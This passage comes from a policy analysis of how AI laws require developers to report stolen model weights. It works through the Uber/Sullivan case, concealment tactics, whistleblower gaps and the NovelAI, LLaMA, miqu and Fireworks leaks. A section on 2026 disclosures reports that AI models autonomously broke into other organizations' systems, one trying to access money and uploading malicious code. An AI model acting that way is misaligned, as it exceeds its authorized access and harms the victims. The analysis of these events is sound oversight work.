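In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied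 US high court review of conviction* (2026).

Hacking into a developer's storage to copy its weights is normally also a federal felony, so an executive who paid the thief to sign a false statement could commit misprision even if no AI law required a report. Sullivan's obstruction charge, however, depended on the FTC's open investigation, and prosecutors described his misprision as taking active steps to hide the hack. An executive who simply tells nobody about a theft while no investigation is under way runs a much smaller legal risk.

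### Less obvious ways to avoid a report

A developer can keep a theft quiet without deciding to hide it, by describing the event so that no duty seems to apply, as Uber did when it described the hack as research. That description did not help Sullivan in court. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) held on appeal that Uber could not make the hackers' access lawful by authorizing it afterward. The decision concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the same reasoning suits "unauthorized access" to weights. However, if a researcher has permission in advance and stays within its limits when opening the weights file to prove that a flaw exists, the developer has nothing to report.

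Companies more commonly call an incident minor, and they are often honest in doing so. They did not respond at all to 30 of the 86 attacks they treated as immaterial. Share prices did not fall significantly after these attacks, so most of them probably were minor. An unlisted AI developer has no share price to test its claim against, and it might lose little money from the theft of a dangerous model.

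The company can also avoid learning more. After a break-in, lawyers sometimes ask forensic experts not to write a final report, because opponents could obtain it in a lawsuit. This may be sensible legal advice, but it leaves no written finding that an intruder copied the weights. Another method is to limit who knows, as Sullivan did when he kept the hack from Uber's general counsel and told his team to say outside the security group that "this investigation does not exist".

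The injury condition in the state laws makes it easier for a developer to keep a theft quiet. The developer can avoid looking for victims, or read the condition narrowly and decide that the theft didn't cause an injury. It makes that judgment alone and doesn't have to explain to anyone why it filed no report, so it can keep the theft from the government without lying.

### The disclosures of 2026

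Developers do sometimes disclose incidents. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents.

OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent about the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. OpenAI also acknowledged the takeover of the German wiki only after outside researchers had found it.

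Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor, because the company could have decided not to look for incidents or kept the results to itself. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and it found that several Claude models had broken into three organizations, starting as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository.

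Even so, the disclosures of 2026 are weak evidence that developers would voluntarily report a theft of weights. Each of those incidents had victims outside the company who might have noticed the intrusion and traced it, so silence was risky. A theft of weights has no outside victim at first, and the thief has good reason to keep quiet too. An escaped model is embarrassing but also shows that the developer's technology is powerful, while a theft shows only that its security failed.

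OpenAI's request for stricter rules in California could also be self-interested, even apart from the argument that such rules burden smaller rivals. If every developer has to disclose its failures, the first to do so no longer looks uniquely careless. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended model behavior. A shared standard would help an honest company most, since it already discloses its failures while its competitors may not.

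### Protecting employees who speak up

When a company hides a theft, its employees are the people most likely to know. In California, any employee may tell the attorney general that a developer failed to file a required report, and the developer may not retaliate, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, agree that the protection covers all employees, though they think the law puts a heavy burden on them. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation. The protection for warnings about dangers that break no law covers only staff in critical safety roles, which is how a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press described the protection as a whole.

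For stolen weights, this protection has the same gap as the reporting duty. If nobody has been hurt, a developer that stays silent has broken no reporting rule, so the employee has no such violation to report. The employee would then need the narrower protection for staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer could probably rely on this after the theft of a model that can help make biological weapons. Relying on it would be harder if the model was mainly useful to human hackers, because the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that people direct.

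SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often use them to test models. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, but amendments in September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that cosponsored the bill, told the Public Press that wider coverage would have let more people misuse the protections and expose trade secrets. That concern is fair for leaks to the press but much weaker for private reports to the attorney general. Federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors and cover warnings about hazards before anyone is hurt.

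New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law may better protect someone who reports an early theft. LawAI points out that the general law covers contractors as well as employees, and that it protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

Retaliation is also cheap for the company. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for it, though the employee can also sue for damages. By comparison, Aschenbrenner says he gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares because he would not sign an agreement that came with them. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address companies taking back shares from staff who speak out.

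It is doubtful that SB 53 would have protected Aschenbrenner. To qualify, his job would have had to involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and alignment research might not count. His memo would also have had to describe a catastrophic danger, which was hard to show with the models of 2023. The law might have helped him more by requiring large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and to brief their boards on them every quarter. His warning could then have reached OpenAI's board without his name on it.

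### Making reports cheaper and silence riskier

The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a developer only a little. It doesn't bind an American court, and a shareholder who sues over a theft can rely on the facts without an admission.

Legal immunity would go further. CIRCIA, the federal law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, bars lawsuits against a company for filing a required report and keeps the report from being used as evidence against it. AI laws could copy this, or they could also protect the company from lawsuits over the theft itself. Suppose lawsuits account for $100 million of the $300 million cost of a public report, and only companies that report are immune from them. With no penalty for silence, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 66.7% to 44.4%. But the broader immunity would also protect a developer that left its weights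 on an open server, and it would deny compensation to people harmed by the theft. Protecting only the report is a better compromise, even though it gives companies less reason to report.

Outside assessors working inside the company would make it riskier for a developer to hide a breach. If they raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to make a public report worthwhile would fall from $2.55 billion to $150 million. To do this, they would need access to the storage logs and security tickets, and the right to tell the government about a theft without the developer's approval. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in lacked that freedom because OpenAI chose which 18 days they could examine. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessment only for very large developers. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work the Center for AI Safety summarizes,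 also warns that assessors have a reason to be lenient if the developer pays them.

Aviation-style reporting would help most with mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect an engineer who left the weights exposed overnight and told a neutral office the next morning, even if a manager preferred to say nothing. It would do little to stop an executive from hiding a known theft. Preventing that requires a clear legal duty to report and a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

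## Known leaks tested against today's definitions

Four publicly known leaks show how the reporting rules would work. Three happened before any AI reporting law applied: a breach at NovelAI in 2022, the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the appearance online of a Mistral model called miqu in 2024. The fourth, at the hosting company Fireworks AI, happened in October 2026. The three older models were far too small for today's rules. If all four models had been large enough, every leak would have met the access test in the FRONTIER Act bill, but none would have met the injury condition in state law.

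### What happened

NovelAI sells an online service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder got into its code repositories, and its source code and the weights of its image model soon spread through file-sharing networks. The company announced the breach within days. GitHub's public log of takedown notices (2022) lists one for NovelAI dated 30 November, so the company was probably still trying to remove copies eight weeks after the breach. The known harm was commercial, because hobbyists could now make the pictures NovelAI charged for.

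Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (Vincent, 2023) reports that someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan a week later. Futurism inferred in *Loose Lips* that the leaker was most likely someone with early access. Meta didn't deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it kept giving researchers access.

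Commentators worried about spam, scams and disinformation, but nobody has publicly linked the leaked files to a death or an injury. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that criminals would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's license. Stanford researchers, for example, had trained a version called Alpaca but withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

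Miqu appeared online around 28 January 2024. In most user tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some users guessed that Mistral had made it. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported, but didn't name the customer. The leaked copy was quantized (its weights had been rounded to save space) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a copy. Mensch suggested that the person who posted it credit Mistral, but didn't demand that they take it down.

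Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but in an update on 9 November it said the intruder had reached "incomplete model weights" in a limited number of accounts (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). A second intrusion, on 24 October, came through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines.

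Fireworks blamed the first intrusion on a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Claims Journal reported in *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) that the company also told the police. The public accounts don't identify whose weights the intruder reached.

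### Whether the models were large enough

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The model uses about two of them to process the token and about four to calculate how its weights should change. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations

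Even the training of all four LLaMA models together took only about 9.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

Mistral built miqu by training Meta's Llama 2 further. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Mistral hasn't published how much training it added. To reach 10^25 operations, it would have needed another 22 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as Meta used, which is implausible for a company then less than a year old.

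The formula suits language models better than image generators, so chip time gives a better estimate for NovelAI's model. The company had adapted Stable Diffusion, a public model whose developers reported using 150,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s to train it. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so training Stable Diffusion took at most about 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Multiple needed to reach the EU threshold | Multiple needed to reach the US threshold |
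|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, largest version | 5.5 × 10^23 | 18 | 183 |
| Miqu, counting only Llama 2's training | 8.4 × 10^23 | 12 | 119 |
| NovelAI's image model, counting only Stable Diffusion's training at full chip speed | 1.7 × 10^23 | 59 | 590 |

None of these leaks would therefore have to be reported today under the AI laws, the FRONTIER Act bill or the Code of Practice. NovelAI's model might not count as a general-purpose model in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at 10^23 training operations. Real training runs use well under half of a chip's maximum speed, so the model may have fallen below that threshold.

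The weights stolen from Fireworks probably fell outside the AI laws too, though this depends on the customer. Suppose a customer had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing, here about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. To reach the American threshold, the customer would have to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Few companies that rent a host's machines train on either scale.

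### The verdicts for larger models

The table shows whether the developer would have to report each leak if the model had instead passed 10^26 operations. A model at that threshold, with as many training tokens per parameter as the largest LLaMA, would have about 880 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens. The other assumptions are that each model was as far ahead of or behind the open-weight models of its day as it really was, that New York's law is in force, and that the developer sells in Europe and has signed the Code.

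| Event | California and New York as enacted | Risk test | Access test | EU Act alone | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | No | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| LLaMA, 2023 | No | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Miqu, 2024 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Fireworks, 2026 | No | Doubtful | Probably, by the model's owner | Probably not | Probably, by the model's owner |

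None of the four cases appears to meet the California or New York definition, because no known injury resulted from access to the weights. An injury may still have gone unnoticed, since anyone could download LLaMA.

The Fireworks breach did affect other companies. David reports that an attacker used the company's credentials to read the driver's license data of Uber drivers. Separately, a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of records containing passwords and other credentials. This led to Cursor's marketplace serving a tampered coding extension for about 11 hours. Even if malicious code in the extension had injured someone, the weights clause still wouldn't have applied, because the injury would have resulted from the stolen credentials.

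Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on 10 November, because state breach laws cover license numbers, though not weights.

**The risk test.** LLaMA is the strongest case for a report under this test. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and the leak gave everyone a model that was better than the free alternatives. Leaking a model of covered size with a similar lead could well make severe harm more likely, especially if, like LLaMA, it had no safety training that users would first have to remove. Meta could make only a weak argument that it had already accepted much of the risk by sending the weights to researchers, because approved researchers are identifiable and answer to an institution.

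Miqu is a doubtful case because Mixtral, which was about as capable, was already free to download. The leak helped people who wanted a slightly better model, but it gave criminals little that they couldn't get legally. An image generator is even less likely to raise the risk of mass casualties, however much computing went into it. The answer for Fireworks would depend on what the models could do and whether the intruder had enough of each one to run it.

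NovelAI is the simplest case under the access test, since the company had given the intruder no permission at all. LLaMA and miqu probably leaked through licensees, which also counts as exfiltration. Mensch's statement that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly" would have been a weak argument against this, because giving a model to selected customers isn't publishing it, and Mensch himself described what happened as a leak. His relaxed response to the person who posted the model came too late to authorize the copying.

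The Fireworks case is harder because "incomplete" could mean either part of a finished model's file or a model still in training. If the intruder reached only part of a finished model's file, the missing part wouldn't matter, but a model still in training might not yet have passed the threshold. The customer would have to make any report, unless the model was Fireworks' own.

**The EU Act alone.** The Act probably doesn't require a report in any of the four cases, because none led to a harm on its list. The best argument for requiring one in NovelAI's case is that the theft seriously harmed its property, since the stolen model competed directly with its paid service, but harm to a provider's own property probably doesn't count.

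Meta could also argue that Article 2(6) of the Act excludes LLaMA. The article covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research, and Meta offered LLaMA to researchers under a noncommercial license. The Commission could answer that Meta also wanted LLaMA to help its business, so research wasn't the sole purpose. If the exclusion applied, Meta wouldn't have to report the leak even if it led to a death.

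Under the EU Code, a signatory should probably report the NovelAI theft as exfiltration, though the Code's conflict with the Act's definition is unresolved and affects all four cases. Leaks from licensees raise another problem, because the Code refers to weights leaving "secure storage" without specifying whose. A business customer's server probably counts, since Mistral had few early customers and could set security rules for them, but a researcher's laptop is less likely to.

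This is one reason the LLaMA verdict is only "doubtful". The research exclusion is another, since the Code can't extend the Act to models the Act excludes. In reality, Meta hasn't signed the Code, though Mistral has.

### Leaks by licensed recipients

The LLaMA and miqu leaks probably both came from people who had the weights legitimately, so better defenses on the developer's own servers wouldn't have stopped them. A developer could argue that weights are no longer "unreleased" once researchers have copies, and that the state laws' rules on security frameworks therefore don't cover them. It would still have to report the leak under the access test.

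A developer that sends identical files to many licensed laboratories may also have trouble working out which one leaked them. A different watermark in each copy would narrow the search to one laboratory, if the mark survives rounding and further training. Lawmakers could reasonably require such watermarks for models above the threshold, along with contracts that make each licensee report a suspected leak to the developer within a day. Otherwise the developer may be able to tell the government only that the file is online.

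Signatories of the Code already have a reason to limit the number of licensees. A company that shared unreleased weights with hundreds of academics would have to list in its registry hundreds of computers it doesn't control. This would have made Meta's approach in 2023 difficult. Limiting licensees hinders research, but a developer could reduce the harm by letting academics use the model on the developer's own servers.

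### Leaks that outsiders notice first

The awareness standard is easy to meet once someone posts a file publicly. A developer can download the file and compare its fingerprint with the original's in minutes, or look for a watermark if someone has changed the file. Suppose Meta had recognized LLaMA on 3 March 2023, the day it appeared on 4chan. A report would have been due on 6 March under a 72-hour rule, on 8 March under the Code and on 18 March in California. The Verge published Vincent's article on 8 March, so a report filed on the deadline under the Code or in California might have reached the government no earlier than the article appeared.

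A 72-hour clock started at miqu's first posting would have run out on about 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. Mistral could reasonably have claimed a later start, because an anonymous file that resembles a company's model isn't necessarily that model. Users had to test the file before the resemblance was clear, but Mistral could have settled the question well before they did by comparing it with the original. Under the reasonable-belief standard, the clock should start once the developer has seen credible public tests that point to its model, even if its chief executive hasn't confirmed the leak.

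A confidential report is still useful after a leak becomes public, because it can include facts that the developer doesn't announce. Mensch didn't reveal which customer was responsible or when the employee made the copy. A government would want to know whether that customer also had newer models. But none of the American texts requires a report to include those details, so a developer could comply by repeating what was already in the news.

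Fireworks, the host, noticed the intrusion, and its customers learned of it later. David's timeline shows that Fireworks alerted Uber on 9 October, three days after discovering the first breach. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes the notices sent to Notion, a software company that was also a customer. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. On 6 November it warned that they might also have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which data was affected.

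If a frontier developer had learned about its weights on the same schedule, the message of 2 November probably wouldn't have triggered any reporting deadline. The warning of 6 November would have given it grounds for suspicion, so a report under the Code would have been due on 11 November. Under a 72-hour rule, the report would have been due on 9 November if the warning supported a reasonable belief, and on 11 November if only the confirmation did. In each case, an on-time report would have come more than two weeks after the second intrusion and more than a month after Fireworks discovered the first. Requiring hosts to notify the owners of weights within 24 hours of a suspected breach would save more time than shortening the deadline for developers.

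### Models that developers later release

Meta released Llama 2, a better model than LLaMA, on 18 July 2023, within five months of the LLaMA leak. Anyone who accepted the license could download it, and most businesses could use it free of charge. A planned release weakens the case for reporting a leak under a risk test, because the leak mostly gives people early access to a model they would soon have had anyway. There is still some reason to report, because developers often do their final safety tests and training shortly before release, and they sometimes decide not to release a model after all.

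Under the access test, a later release doesn't remove the duty to report, because the duty arises when someone takes the weights. If Meta had missed a deadline of 6 March 2023 under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum total from its daily penalty would have reached $134 million by the day Meta released Llama 2 and, oddly, would have kept growing after that. Congress could amend the bill to stop the daily penalty once the developer publishes the same model or a better one. The developer should still have to report the leak, because whoever leaked one model may have access to the next.

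### No confirmed theft from a leading developer

There is no public confirmation that anyone stole model weights from a leading developer in 2025 or 2026. Leading companies did lose control of other material, but none of the weights clauses covers these leaks. Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, then had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub (The Decoder, *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*). A wrong setting in its publishing system also exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some about an unreleased model (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*). After someone offered code for sale that closely resembled code leaked in May, Mistral denied in September 2026 that hackers had broken in again (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*).

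The intruders at Hugging Face came closer to the kind of storage that holds weights. They reached internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

The reliability of this record depends on what thieves do with the weights. The NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu leaks all became known because someone put the files online, and a leading developer's newest model would attract far more attention than any of them. Suppose there had been three thefts, each with a 90% chance of becoming public. The chance that all three would stay hidden is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a spy kept each copy private and the chance of exposure fell to 10%, that figure would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. So a leading developer's secret weights are very unlikely to have been published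 without the public noticing, but the lack of news is only slight evidence that no one has stolen weights and kept them private.

Companies also disclose late. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI more than a year afterward. The AI music company Suno discovered in November 2025 that source code had been stolen. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that Suno confirmed the theft in a statement to the news site 404 Media. The music site Nialler9 reports that Suno hadn't notified its users. Suno said the code was outdated and the intruder had taken no sensitive personal information. A developer could describe the theft of an old model similarly.

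A developer may not know that a theft has happened. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He began copying files in May 2022, but Google didn't discover this until December 2023. The files weren't model weights, but he took them from one of the best-defended companies in the industry, and he had permission to see them.
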